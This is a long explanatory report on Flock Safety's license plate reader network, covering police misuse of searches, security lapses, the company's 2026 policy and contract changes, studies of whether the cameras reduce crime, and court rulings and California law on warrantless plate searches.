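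Sheriff Adam King told 404 Media in 2025 that the woman's family feared she would bleed to death, and that deputies wanted to get her to a hospital, not to stop her from having an abortion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation later obtained case records that described a "death investigation" and a discussion with prosecutors about whether they could charge her. Deputies may also have been worried about her health, but the records make it hard to believe this was only a welfare check.

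Whichever account is right, the search used the system as Flock had built it. Data sharing let a Texas deputy search cameras in states where abortion is legal without giving the police there a chance to consider the reason first. The search came to light because the deputy gave such a specific reason in the log, and probably no one would have noticed an entry that said only "missing person" or "investigation."

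The same problem makes searches about protests hard to judge. The Electronic Frontier Foundation reported in November 2025 that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests over about ten months. Police can have ordinary reasons for such a search, like investigating an assault or vandalism at a march, but they could also use it to find out who attended. If the only reason logged is "protest", a reviewer can't tell which purpose the officer had.

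### Exposed feeds and a stolen camera

Outsiders have also gotten into Flock's devices and data without a police account. WPTV, a Florida television station, reported that Flock had exposed feeds from some of its Condor video cameras to the internet. Outsiders could watch live, view about a month of recordings, and delete them. Flock said the exposure affected only a small number of cameras and called it "an isolated configuration issue."

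*Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) reported in September 2026 that hackers had extracted the software from a Flock camera. They had stolen the camera and recovered 1.6 million images from it, according to *Former Secret Service cybercrime expert weighs in on privacy* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The expert said the hackers had not breached Flock's cloud network, so the theft did not give them access to the national archive of license plate reads.

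Days later, Flock's chief information security officer wrote that thieves could access only a "limited number of images" on older cameras. If the stolen camera recorded about 5,500 cars a day, the network's average per camera, and kept ten pictures of each, 1.6 million images would cover about a month of traffic, or longer if it kept fewer pictures per car.

Data about the cameras themselves also leaked. In November 2025, Joshua Michael told Flock that it had exposed an access key for an outside map service. Flock fixed the problem by December and saw no sign that anyone had taken data. On September 22, 2026, a website published the names, types and locations of customers' devices. According to van Pelt (2026), in *Flock now says it got hacked mere weeks before Bishop Fox arrived*, Flock accused Michael of using the key to take the information. The company told customers that the data included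 no plate images or video.

Van Pelt, a critic of Flock, quotes the company's customer notice in full. By that account, Flock apparently did not know for about ten months that someone had copied the data. In March 2026, during those ten months, Castaldo (2026) dismissed public claims about breaches as misleading and wrote in *Flock Safety Cybersecurity* that there was "no evidence of risk to customer data or systems."

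### What Flock changed in August 2026

Flock announced most of its changes on August 13, less than two weeks after the Post's investigation. Techdirt's *Flock Safety Decides To Implement A Few Changes* (2026) reports that Langley apologized that day in a CBS News interview, after listening to an interview with a woman affected by the abuse.

Flock will require every police customer to use Audit Assistance by the end of 2026, which is the most important change for cases like Albany's. The tool had been optional since April, and only a little over a third of customers had adopted it. Flock will also automatically suspend an officer's access when their search pattern looks abnormal, until an administrator reviews it.

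A lockout could have stopped the Florida officer long before his 700th search. It may be less effective against an officer who runs one or two improper searches, since those look much like ordinary work. The review also stays inside the department. The Institute for Justice cites a Georgia police chief who tracked his ex-girlfriend and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times. In a small department, the administrator reviewing an alert about the chief's searches might work for the chief. Security Management's *Clocking Flock* noted that many of the changes depend on customers to enforce them.

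Flock argues that its system makes abuse easier to catch because every search leaves a record. Paige Todd, one of the company's founders, said accountability "makes abuse visible in the first place." This is partly right, since an officer who sits in a car outside an ex-wife's house leaves no log, and the arrests in Georgia suggest that software can find misuse that supervisors had missed. But Flock kept logs for years before it offered that software in April 2026, and by then the Florida searches had been going on for about 19 months. The network also let officers follow people without the many hours of driving this would once have taken.

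Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told AP that anyone with policing experience could have foreseen officers' "curiosity searches," because earlier police databases had the same problem.

By the end of the year, Flock will also require a case code for every search, which has been optional since July 2025. Officers will be able to skip the code in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for review. The requirement should make it harder to enter only "investigation", but it would not necessarily stop an officer who uses the number of a real case. According to *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026), an officer in San Jose, California, searched for a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence and told the cousin where she had been. A search like that could have had a real case number attached.

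Flock's new filters let a city block outside searches for some offenses, but they depend on the offense the outside officer selects, which was the point in dispute in Texas. The filters might not have blocked the Johnson County deputy's search in a city that allowed searches for missing people.

The seven-day default shortens the history a stalker can search, but an officer can still check every day where someone has just been. It also doesn't change existing customers' retention periods. Defense lawyers may have reason to worry about "Evidence Mode," which lets detectives choose which reads to keep longer. Florida police arrested Isaacs six months after the crash, and by then a seven-day system would have deleted any read that could help her unless investigators had chosen to save it.

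In early August, Flock began requiring all users to confirm their identity in a second way when they log in, such as with a code sent to a phone. This makes a stolen or borrowed password harder to use, but it does not stop a former employee whose own account still works.

None of these measures would have prevented Feder's stop. Langley responded to that case by saying that officers must confirm an alert before acting on it, which they were already expected to do. He announced no change to how the software matches plates. The measures also don't address investigators who assume too much because a car looks similar.

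Critics generally thought the changes were too small. The ACLU wrote on its blog that shorter retention could be "a step in the right direction" but called the other measures "retreads." Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice said the changes still let police officers decide whom to search for, a decision he thinks judges should make. Chuck Wexler, who runs the Police Executive Research Forum, thought a balance between privacy and policing was possible but "more likely to come from department policy than company changes."

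### The security review

Flock hired the security company Bishop Fox to try to break into its cameras, software and cloud systems between January and March 2026. Flock published a summary on September 22. Castaldo (2026), in *Flock Security Testing 2026*, reports 36 issues, two of them critical and seven of high severity, and says Bishop Fox confirmed that Flock had fixed all nine. In total, Flock had fixed 24 of the 36. The summary's breakdown by severity adds up to only 28, and Flock gives the full report only to customers, so the public can't tell what the other eight were.

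The fixes include a startup check on older cameras that blocks unauthorized software, which should make a stolen camera harder to break into. Flock's first-generation cameras will keep running Android 8.1, an old operating system, and the company will write its own security patches instead of replacing the cameras.

Flock also promised researchers a safe way to report flaws and receive credit. In October it announced that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had authorized the company to assign the standard public identifiers for vulnerabilities. Van Pelt wrote on October 3 that Flock had not yet published any security advisories under its new policy.

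### Do the new contract terms give cities what they asked for?

On August 21, Flock revised its standard contract. Haley (2026), in *Building on Trust*, describes the new terms, which go some way toward what the LAPD had demanded in July:

| What the LAPD wanted | What Flock announced |
|---|---|
| City owns the data | Customers own their data |
| No passing data to other organizations | Sharing without permission counts as a breach of contract |
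| No training AI on the data | No such ban |
| Civil penalties for unlawful sharing | Existing legal remedies, with no set penalty |
| Clear terms on breach notification | A new security addendum, with no notification deadline mentioned |

Some of the revisions reverse changes Flock had made months earlier. The ACLU's Stanley reviewed the company's February 2026 terms and found that Flock had dropped a flat promise not to sell customer data and made it harder for cities to leave when a council declined to fund the contract. The August terms restore the promise and remove the language that limited councils' funding decisions. They also remove a clause that let Flock give confidential data to a government agency in an emergency without asking the customer.

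Stanley's other objections appear to stand. The February terms gave Flock a perpetual right to use customer data to improve its services, required private arbitration under Georgia law and expanded the company's protection from liability. Haley announced no changes to these terms. Flock has defended the perpetual right by saying that it serves many customers and can't stop using data each time a contract expires. That is a practical reason to keep software already trained on the data, but a weaker reason to keep using the data itself.

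The revised terms forbid customers from using Flock to stalk or harass anyone, and let the company suspend access when it reasonably suspects a violation. In October, Langley went further and said Flock would "immediately" drop police customers that break the law, according to TechRadar's *‘We shouldn’t pause progress’*, but neither the terms nor his pledge gives the driver a remedy.

Cities that negotiated their own agreements do not get the new terms automatically. The terms Haley described also do not require Flock to tell customers when it adds a feature. Techdirt's *Cop Shops Keep On Dropping Flock Like It’s Hot* (2026) recounts that Police Chief Kenneth Fitzgerald of Bellingham, Massachusetts, had told residents the system was "a license plate reader only." He dropped the company after learning that his department's cameras came with an AI tool for searching in plain language.

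## Do license plate readers solve or prevent crime?

Fixed license plate readers probably reduce car theft. The best study so far found that thefts fell by about 11 percent in the year after police departments turned on their first cameras. Cameras have also supplied important leads in murders and other serious crimes, but researchers have not shown that departments with plate readers solve more of those crimes overall.

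### What would count as evidence

Police departments and camera companies say plate readers recover stolen cars, help solve other crimes, and deter crime.

Suppose someone steals the silver pickup on Monday, and an alert from a pole camera leads officers to it on Wednesday. The department can count one recovery, but the owner might have found the pickup anyway on Thursday, abandoned a few streets away. To show that cameras lead to more recoveries, researchers need to compare how many stolen cars are recovered, and how quickly, in places with cameras and in similar places without them.

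For other crimes, the most useful measure is the clearance rate, which is the share of reported crimes that police solve, usually by arresting someone. If cameras help police solve crimes, the rate should rise more in places that install them than in places that don't.

If the cameras deter crime, the number of crimes should fall, again compared with similar places. Researchers would also have to check that thieves hadn't just moved to the next town. Even then, deterrence might not be the cause, since arresting a few prolific thieves also reduces theft.

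### Experiments with patrol cars

The strongest studies of plate readers are two randomized experiments from more than a decade ago, both with readers mounted on patrol cars. Officers used the readers in places chosen at random, so other differences between places with and without them should have evened out.

For *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots* (2011), Lum, Hibdon, Cave and colleagues picked 30 hot spots in Alexandria and Fairfax County, Virginia, and assigned 15 of them to patrols with plate readers. Officers swept through each area scanning cars, then parked and scanned the passing traffic. The patrols had no detectable effect on crime.

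*Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (Taylor, Koper and Woods, 2012) compared plate readers with the older method of checking plates by hand. A four-officer squad in Mesa, Arizona, used readers on some routes and manual checks on others. The readers led to more recoveries and arrests, but car theft did not fall on the routes where the squad used them. According to Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*, theft did fall on the routes with manual checks in the weeks after the patrols. The manual checks may therefore have deterred more thieves than the readers did.

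Neither experiment is a good guide to the effects of a dense network of fixed cameras. A patrol car scanned each hot spot only during short visits, while fixed cameras run constantly and build a searchable archive. The experiments were also small. With readers at only 15 hot spots, the Virginia researchers could easily have missed an 11 percent fall in theft.

The experiments are also a poor guide to the LAPD's roughly 1,500 patrol-car readers, since neither tested anything on that scale.

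### Fixed cameras in Charlotte and Atlantic City

*The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (Koper and Lum, 2019) examined how often and how quickly police closed cases after Charlotte, North Carolina, installed nearly 100 fixed readers. Police solved more car thefts and robberies in the parts of the city with the most plate readers. But after the study adjusted for differences between the cases, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance, according to the Reason Foundation. Charlotte also had a real-time crime center and many ordinary surveillance cameras, and the study could not separate their effects from those of the plate readers.

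Results from Buffalo, New York, also depended on the method of analysis. Andrew Wheeler and Scott Phillips studied police roadblocks equipped with plate readers there in 2017. A simple before-and-after comparison showed a fall in violent crime, but adjusting for the season showed a rise.

Atlantic City, New Jersey, is a good place to study fixed cameras because it lies on an island. Police put readers at every entrance and exit, according to *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader Technology* (Shjarback and Sarkos, 2025). Shootings, car thefts and property crime then fell, but violent crime as a whole did not. Monthly averages fell 20 percent for car thefts, 34 percent for property crime and almost 40 percent for fatal shootings, according to *A Cop's Case for Flock*, by the police officer Ned Donovan in Works in Progress. Police also solved a larger share of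 shootings, but the increase could have been due to chance.

The city started another crime-fighting program in the same month the cameras went live, so the study can't show how much of the drop was due to the cameras. Most kinds of crime were also falling nationally, but car theft wasn't, so the 20 percent drop in thefts is harder to explain by the national trend.

### The study of 216 police agencies

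The criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams released a much larger study in 2026, which they describe in City Journal. They identified the month when each of 216 police agencies turned on its first fixed camera, then compared monthly crime figures at those agencies with figures at about 1,800 others.

| Outcome | Change after the first camera |
|---|---|
| Car thefts | Down about 11 percent in the first year |
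| Other property crime | No similar fall |
| Share of car thefts cleared by arrest | Up about 16 percent, but the rise began before the cameras |
| Share of stolen cars recovered | No detectable change |
| Time to recovery, for cars that police recovered | About six hours shorter |

The rise in arrests is small in absolute terms. American police cleared 8.2 percent of car thefts by arrest in 2023. A 16 percent increase would raise that to about 9.5 percent, which is about 13 more arrests for every 1,000 thefts.

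The 11 percent fall in thefts is the most important result because the study compares many places that had fixed cameras with places that had none. But departments chose when to install the cameras, often as part of a broader push against car theft, according to Mourtgos and Adams. Arrests were already rising in the few months before the cameras went live, so some of these efforts had probably begun by then.

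Mourtgos and Adams argue that a general drop in crime would have reduced other property crime too. That is a good reason to rule out a citywide trend, but not the push against car theft, because a new auto theft squad could also reduce car theft and leave burglary unchanged.

Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) found that car thefts fell most in places where car theft had been worst. Flock concludes that cameras help most where the problem is worst, but some departments may have bought cameras at the peak of a wave of thefts that was about to subside anyway.

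Flock supplied the installation records but says it did not fund the study or influence its design. The study is still a working paper and covers cameras installed between 2017 and 2023, when the network was smaller. In *Do Flock cameras actually reduce crime?*, an article for the Institute for Justice, Ingraham (2026) argues that the study's limitations prevent firm conclusions. The institute wants police to get a warrant before searching older plate reads.

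### Flock's own figures

Flock Safety's *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* (2024) claims that the company's cameras help solve more than 700,000 crimes a year. According to the company's *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve, Anyway?*, Flock surveyed its customers between April and June 2023 and combined their answers with FBI crime data. It then used regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, to estimate the cameras' contribution.

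Flock employees carried out the study, and two academics oversaw it. One of them, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, later said, "I personally would have done things much differently," according to 404 Media's *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*. He said the information police departments collected was "too varied and incomplete" for meaningful statistical analysis.

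Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026) uses a different measure, the share of solved cases in which Flock's technology assisted, and estimates it at 20 percent in places that use the technology. Nearly 700 police agencies answered the company's survey, but the 20 percent figure relies on the 307 that estimated the share themselves. Flock used FBI data to give more weight to agencies with more crime and extended the result to all its customers.

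The weighting stops small departments from dominating the result, but it can't correct an agency's poor estimate. Flock also checked that the responding agencies were similar in population to its customers as a whole, but they could still have been unusually enthusiastic about the cameras. "Assisted" is also a loose term that could cover both the lead that identified a killer and a routine check that confirmed what detectives already knew.

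The newer claim is probably smaller than the older one, though it sounds larger. Flock says its customers' jurisdictions account for at least 40 percent of the country's crime. If Flock assisted in a fifth of the cases solved there, it assisted in about 8 percent of cases solved nationally. Most reported crimes go unsolved, so that would be roughly 4 percent of reported crime at most, compared with 10 percent in the 2024 claim. The two surveys may have counted different offenses, but the percentage should have risen because Flock's network grew between them.

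In Flock's survey, 42 percent of agencies also said its cameras helped recover at least half of their stolen cars. Mourtgos and Adams found no increase in the share of stolen cars recovered. Both findings could be right if the cameras mostly led police to cars that someone would have found anyway.

### What police departments count

San Diego reported more than 140,000 searches in 2024 and said the cameras played a key role in 294 cases and 208 arrests. That is about one case for every 480 searches, though it isn't a success rate because officers may search many times in one case. It does show that the number of searches is a poor measure of crimes solved. Police might have solved some of the 294 cases without the cameras, using a witness or a doorbell video.

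Denver reported 446 recovered vehicles. City sources also credited the cameras with removing more than 60 guns from the streets, according to Colorado Politics (2026). When the city installed its cameras in May 2024, other measures against car theft were already under way. A year earlier, police had begun letting owners share their cars' GPS locations if someone stole them, according to Axios' *Reported car thefts plummet in Denver* (2025). Car theft was also falling across Colorado, and fell 34 percent in 2025, according to Kiowa County Press' *Colorado auto theft down 34 percent in 2025* (2026).

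The LAPD's 337 recoveries and 74 arrests also lack a comparison.

Woodburn, a small city in Oregon, kept more useful records. Its police department's *Flock Safety Cameras* (2026) reviewed every investigation during the eight months in 2025 when officers could use the system. They used Flock in 354 of 1,910 investigations, but only 115 of those 354 reports recorded whether it helped. It helped in 81 and did not help in 34. Flock therefore contributed to at least 4 percent of all investigations and at most 17 percent, which assumes it helped in every case where officers used it but recorded no result.

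The department credited Flock with 16 arrests and nine recovered cars. The city was still installing cameras for most of the period these figures cover, so a complete network might have done better. Reported felonies fell from 693 to 581 compared with the same months of 2024, but the department wrote that it did not know whether the cameras had contributed.

Other police departments have been less cautious about before-and-after comparisons. In Eugene, Oregon, the average time to recover a stolen car fell from nearly 50 hours in 2024 to 15.3 hours after police began using plate readers, according to Right Now Oregon's *Eugene Police Say License Plate Readers Cut Stolen Car Recovery Times* (2025). That drop of about 35 hours compares with a typical improvement of about six hours in the study that used comparison cities.

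San Francisco's leaders say cameras helped reduce car crime. Car thefts in the first eight months of 2026 were almost 59 percent lower than in the same months of 2022, and break-ins were down more than 82 percent, according to an NPR analysis summarized in Slashdot's *San Francisco's Car Crime Has Plunged. How Much Credit Does Flock Deserve?* (2026).

But break-ins began falling sharply in September 2023, before the city installed its Flock cameras. *Car Break-Ins Fall 88% From 2017 Peak* (2026), by the local advocacy group GrowSF, credits a police operation that began that month against organized crews and the people who bought their stolen goods. When the city had installed only 100 of its 400 planned readers, property crime was already down 33 percent from the year before, according to the city's *San Francisco's New Public Safety Camera Technology Delivering Early Results*. The cameras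 may still have helped keep car crime low afterward.

Critics of the cameras can misuse the same kind of comparison. Carter (2026), in *5,000 Flock Cameras Cover Atlanta, Yet The Police Are Resolving Fewer Crimes*, reports that Atlanta's clearance rates have fallen in recent years. A shortage of detectives could lower the rate even if the cameras were helping, and the rate might have fallen further without the cameras.

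### The case from murders and other serious crimes

The police argument for license plate readers is strongest for crimes in which a car is the only lead. In Atlantic City, vehicles were involved in 53 percent of shootings in the two years before the cameras expanded, according to Donovan.

The Richmond Police Department (2025) in California said its Flock cameras had identified a suspect's vehicle in 12 homicide cases since April 2023. It said many of the cases the cameras had helped with, including murders, "would most likely remain unsolved" without that data. The department also counted 272 arrests and 258 recovered cars.

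Police in Richmond, Virginia, caught suspects within 33 minutes of a killing in 2024, their chief said in Axios' *Richmond police defend Flock cameras as backlash grows* (2026). The Woodburn review describes a man who drove over his ex-girlfriend and evaded arrest for six months, until a Flock alert led police to him.

Such cases are good evidence that a camera can give police a lead they would not otherwise have had, at least at that moment. Woodburn police had been looking for the man for half a year. The claim about Richmond's murders is harder to assess because the department did not say what other evidence detectives had or how many of the 12 cases ended in convictions.

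Solving a few murders may also matter a great deal to a city, even if they are too few to change its clearance rate. The studies of fixed cameras don't show whether the cameras help solve murders, because the Charlotte analysis did not include murders and Mourtgos and Adams did not examine violent crime.

Donovan also argues that cameras spare innocent drivers. He recalls that before plate readers, officers looking for a silver Volkswagen Golf would stop every silver Golf they saw all night. Searching plate reader records can narrow the possibilities first. But police in Florida and San Diego had Flock's records and still jailed people whose cars only resembled the one they wanted. None of these studies measured whether cameras change how many innocent people police stop.

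### What happened when cities switched cameras off

If license plate cameras deter theft, thefts should rise when a city switches the cameras off. Richmond, California, switched its cameras off in November 2025 after learning that outside agencies could have searched its data.

The police department recorded 103 car thefts that month, compared with an average of 68 a month from January to October. The highest earlier monthly total was 88. Other major crimes were close to their monthly average, so a general rise in crime doesn't explain the increase.

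Car thefts kept rising in 2026, up about 29 percent from the same period a year earlier, while arrests of car thieves fell more than 60 percent, according to NBC Bay Area's *Here's what Richmond police say is the reason for more car thieves*. Police blamed the shutdown. The fall in arrests is easy to connect to it, since officers had stopped getting alerts from the cameras. Thefts rose even though car theft was falling nationally.

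But Richmond is only one city, and its monthly totals are small enough that a few prolific thieves could change them. Garry's List, an advocacy site that supported restoring the cameras, argues that thieves targeted Richmond because Oakland and other nearby cities kept theirs on. If so, some of the increase may be thefts that would otherwise have happened in those cities.

In Denver, by contrast, car thefts were lower after the cameras went off. The city's Flock contract expired at the end of March 2026, and thefts that April were 29 percent lower than a year earlier, according to local reporting relayed in Auto Buzz Today's *Denver Shuts Down Flock Cameras, Auto Theft Declines* (2026). But Kiowa County Press' *Colorado auto theft down 35 percent at midyear* (2026) reports that thefts fell by 35 percent across the state in the first half of the year. Denver's fall was therefore no larger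 than the state's, and one month is too short to show whether thieves had noticed that the cameras were off.

Woodburn's police listed cases that the shutdown had hindered, including a homicide in which they could not track the suspect's vehicle. They said they could easily have searched for the vehicles in these cases with a plate reader system. They could not know whether a camera would have photographed those vehicles.

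The many shutdowns of 2026 could provide a better test. Researchers could compare changes in cities that switched off their cameras with changes in similar cities that kept them on, much as Mourtgos and Adams did for installations. They would need to account for cities that soon replaced Flock's cameras with another company's.

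## What limits does the law set?

Police can photograph a license plate on a public road without a warrant. Courts disagree about whether police need one to search weeks of stored plate records, and federal judges gave opposite answers in the fall of 2026. California forbids its police to share these records with federal or out-of-state agencies, but it sets no general limit on how long police can keep them.

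### From a beeper to a phone

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant when they intrude on something a person can reasonably expect to stay private. Drivers can't reasonably expect that of a license plate, because they have to display it.

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police hid a radio beeper in a drum of chemicals and followed the car that carried it. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not a search, since anyone could have watched the car on the road. But the justices left open whether "dragnet type" surveillance would be different.

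In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that investigators conducted a search when they obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had used. The records gave an average of 101 locations a day. People take their phones almost everywhere, so a long record of a phone's locations can reveal its owner's doctor, church and friends. The records also let police trace the man's movements from before they suspected him. The Court said it was not ruling on ordinary security cameras.

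A license plate archive lets police look back in the same way. Detectives can find out where the silver pickup was three weeks ago, before they had any interest in its driver. But the record has many more gaps than a phone's location history. The cameras miss the pickup on streets without one, and they can't track the driver into a clinic.

In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 8–7 that police conducted a search when they looked through images taken from planes over Baltimore. The planes had photographed about 90 percent of the city during the day, and police kept the images for 45 days. The planes did not record at night, and people appeared only as dots, but police could still work out who a dot was from where it started and ended the day, or by checking it against cameras on the ground.

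On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police had conducted a search when they obtained phone location records from Google while investigating the robbery of a Virginia credit union. The records covered only a few hours, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) quotes the Court as saying that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in records of their phone's location, even "for only a limited time."

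*Chatrie* weakens the argument that a short location record is too limited to raise a Fourth Amendment issue. The ruling concerned phones, so it doesn't settle the question for license plate readers. Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor, wrote in Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026) that there was good reason to expect the ruling to make courts rethink plate readers.

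### The Norfolk case

The best-known civil case over Flock cameras comes from Norfolk, Virginia. Two residents, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued the city in October 2024 with lawyers from the Institute for Justice. The Institute for Justice (2026) says the case was the first civil suit over plate readers to survive a government's motion to dismiss.

Norfolk had 176 cameras in 75 clusters, according to *Judge dismisses case alleging use of Flock cameras in Virginia city* (2026). In four and a half months, the cameras photographed Schmidt's car 475 times and Arrington's 325 times, WHRO (2026) reported. That is about 3.5 and 2.4 times a day, compared with 101 locations a day in *Carpenter*.

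In January 2026 the judge ruled for Norfolk because the city's cameras did not capture the whole of anyone's movements. The ruling covered only Norfolk's network as it then stood. The judge wrote that the answer to whether such a system could become unconstitutional was "not today" in Norfolk.

The residents appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the court that had ruled against Baltimore's planes. It must decide whether 75 groups of cameras reveal enough to resemble the Baltimore program. The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* argues that they do, because of what the technology can do with the images. The ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* stresses that separate sightings end up in large, connected databases. The appeal was still pending on October 8, according to *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated the Fourth Amendment* (MacLean and Zwillinger,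 2026).

The planes covered far more of Baltimore than the cameras cover of Norfolk, which helps Norfolk's case. But the Baltimore court rejected the idea that a record is harmless if it has gaps, and the Norfolk judge ruled before *Chatrie*.

### An Oklahoma judge disagrees

On October 1, 2026, Judge Sara Hill ruled in *United States v. Kyle* that a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching license plate records without a warrant. The deputy had seen a car with California plates on the highway and looked it up. The search returned more than 50 sightings in several states over about a month.

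Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026) reports that the deputy gave his reasons as "traffic violation" and "investigation." At that point, Hill wrote, he knew only that the car had a California plate. She called the system "indiscriminate mass surveillance" and said people don't expect a stranger to hold a month-long log of their drives.

Hill acknowledged that nearly every earlier court had ruled the other way. R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) calls her decision the first in the country to find that a Flock search violated a driver's rights. An appeal may not produce a clear ruling on that question, because Hill also found that the deputy had held the driver too long at the roadside. A higher court could throw out the evidence for that reason without ruling on the Flock search.

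Hill had worried about how far networks of license plate cameras might spread. In late November, Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, refused to follow Hill. He wrote that a camera gives police only a snapshot of a car at one moment, and that a court "may not speculate about what the future may hold" for Flock's technology (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*).

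Most judges have sided with the police on license plate cameras, including one in the federal district that covers Los Angeles, who ruled in September, after *Chatrie*. *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026) goes too far in taking recent federal and state cases as a sign that the cameras are unconstitutional.

| Case | What police obtained or cameras recorded | Was it a search? |
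|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter*, Supreme Court, 2018 | About 101 phone locations a day for 127 days | Yes |
| *Porter*, Fifth Circuit, March 2026 | Alerts from a town with about ten cameras | No |
| *Martin*, federal court in Virginia | Three photographs in 30 days | No |
| *Schmidt*, Norfolk, January 2026 | 475 and 325 photographs in four and a half months | No |
| *Riley*, Los Angeles area, September 2026 | Four photographs from each of two cities | No |
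| *Kyle*, Oklahoma, October 2026 | More than 50 sightings in about a month, in several states | Yes |

### How density and retention change the argument

Some of these rulings are easy to reconcile. Techdirt's *Federal Court Says Three Hits From Flock ALPR Cameras Isn’t Enough* quotes the *Martin* court as limiting its decision to the few cameras then in the Richmond, Virginia, area and the few pictures they had taken. In the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Porter* (2026), an officer in Gautier, Mississippi, had received earlier alerts for the same car but couldn't find it in traffic. The judges took this as evidence that the system was limited.

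*Kyle* and the Norfolk ruling are harder to reconcile. At Schmidt's rate, a month of records would hold about 105 photographs, twice as many as the deputy found. The Oklahoma records covered several states and Schmidt's count came from one city, but the judges also seem to disagree about how complete a record must be.

The number of photographs is also a poor measure of how much they reveal. Hundreds of photographs of a commuter passing the same camera twice a day show little except that the person has a job, while a single photograph taken outside an abortion clinic could reveal much more.

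Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025) argues the opposite, saying that the company's cameras take separate still images at fixed places and don't log anyone's location continuously. That is true of each camera, but the argument becomes less persuasive as cities add cameras and share them, because the gaps between the images shrink.

A longer retention period has a similar effect. If cameras photograph a car 3.5 times a day, police could search about 25 reads of it under Flock's new seven-day default, and nearly 1,300 with a one-year limit. Flock stored the LAPD's reads for five years, which would give police about 6,400, roughly half as many locations as investigators had for Carpenter's phone.

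Flock's shorter default retention period may help police in court as well as protect drivers, because it gives judges a reason to see the archive as limited. Sharing across thousands of agencies weakens that argument.

San Jose, California, had nearly 500 cameras and kept plate reads for a year, according to *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* (Nishar and Crocker, 2026) and *Verified Complaint for Injunctive and Declaratory Relief* (EFF, 2025). A Santa Clara County judge nevertheless dismissed a challenge by two nonprofits, ruling that drivers had no reasonable expectation of privacy, *Judge Upholds Calif. City's Use of Police License Plate Reader Data* (2026) reported in October. The nonprofits' lawyers plan to appeal. The Institute for Justice (2026) has a separate federal suit against the city.

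### What a warrant rule would change

To get a warrant, a detective would have to show a judge probable cause to believe the records contained evidence of a crime. The deputy in *Kyle* could not have done so with a California plate. An officer who wanted to know where a former wife had been could not do so either without lying to the judge.

The rule would probably not affect alerts. They don't depend on the archive, so the arguments from *Carpenter* are much weaker for them. MacLean and Zwillinger also caution that *Kyle* does not require a warrant for every search, and that a court could rule differently on a search covering a shorter period or a smaller area.

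Searches without a plate number raise another problem, because a warrant for one would cover many innocent drivers while police looked for a suspect. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, police investigating robberies around Cleveland knew only the make, model and color of the robber's car. They searched two databases for matching cars and found one that had been near the robberies, according to Crocker (2026), in *We’re Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*. The trial judge allowed the evidence but called the issue "a close and difficult constitutional question."

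*Sturdivant* is now before the Sixth Circuit. Other cases have gone to the Fourth, Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, and the Eleventh, which covers Alabama, heard arguments in July. None of these courts covers California, but if they disagree, the Supreme Court is more likely to take up the question.

Even a driver who wins on the constitutional question may get little from it. The usual remedy in a criminal case is to exclude the evidence, but judges often admit it if police reasonably relied on the law at the time. Exclusion also does nothing for someone whom police tracked but never charged, who would have to sue, as Schmidt and Arrington did.

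### California's rules on sharing

California's Senate Bill 34, enacted in 2015, covers plate readers from any company. An agency that uses them must publish a privacy policy, secure the data and log every search. It must also take public comment at a meeting before starting a program. It can share plate data only with another public agency, which the law defines as a state or local body in California.

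Some police departments kept sharing data more widely. In October 2023 the state attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent them a bulletin explaining that the law bars sharing with federal and out-of-state agencies. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General describes the LAPD's current policy as a response to that bulletin, but the Police Commission approved the policy in February 2023, eight months before the bulletin.

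Senate Bill 54, the "sanctuary state" law of 2017, limits what police can do for immigration enforcement. It overlaps with SB 34, but the two laws don't cover all the same cases. If an LAPD officer looks up the silver pickup to help ICE deport its driver, the officer violates SB 54 by using police time for immigration enforcement. If federal agents want the pickup's reads for a drug case, SB 54 may allow the officer to work with them, but SB 34 still bars the department from handing over the reads. An agency that defends a search for Homeland Security Investigations by saying it was about narcotics therefore addresses the objection under SB 54 but not the one under SB 34.

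Los Angeles added its own rule in December 2024, Ordinance 188441, which prohibits the use of any city resources, staff, property or data to support federal immigration enforcement. It applies to every city department, while SB 54 deals mainly with law enforcement. Because the ordinance covers city data, it matters who owns the camera recordings. The LAPD's 2023 agreement let Flock keep rights to them, so the company could have argued that they were not the city's data.

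None of these laws sets a general retention period. SB 34 requires each agency to state one in its policy, but the agency may choose 30 days or five years. In 2025 the legislature passed SB 274, which would have made police delete most plate reads after 60 days, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### Who enforces California's rules

People harmed by a violation of SB 34 can sue whoever knowingly caused the harm. A court can award at least $2,500 in damages, plus lawyers' fees, and can order the violation to stop. It can add punitive damages if the defendant acted willfully or recklessly.

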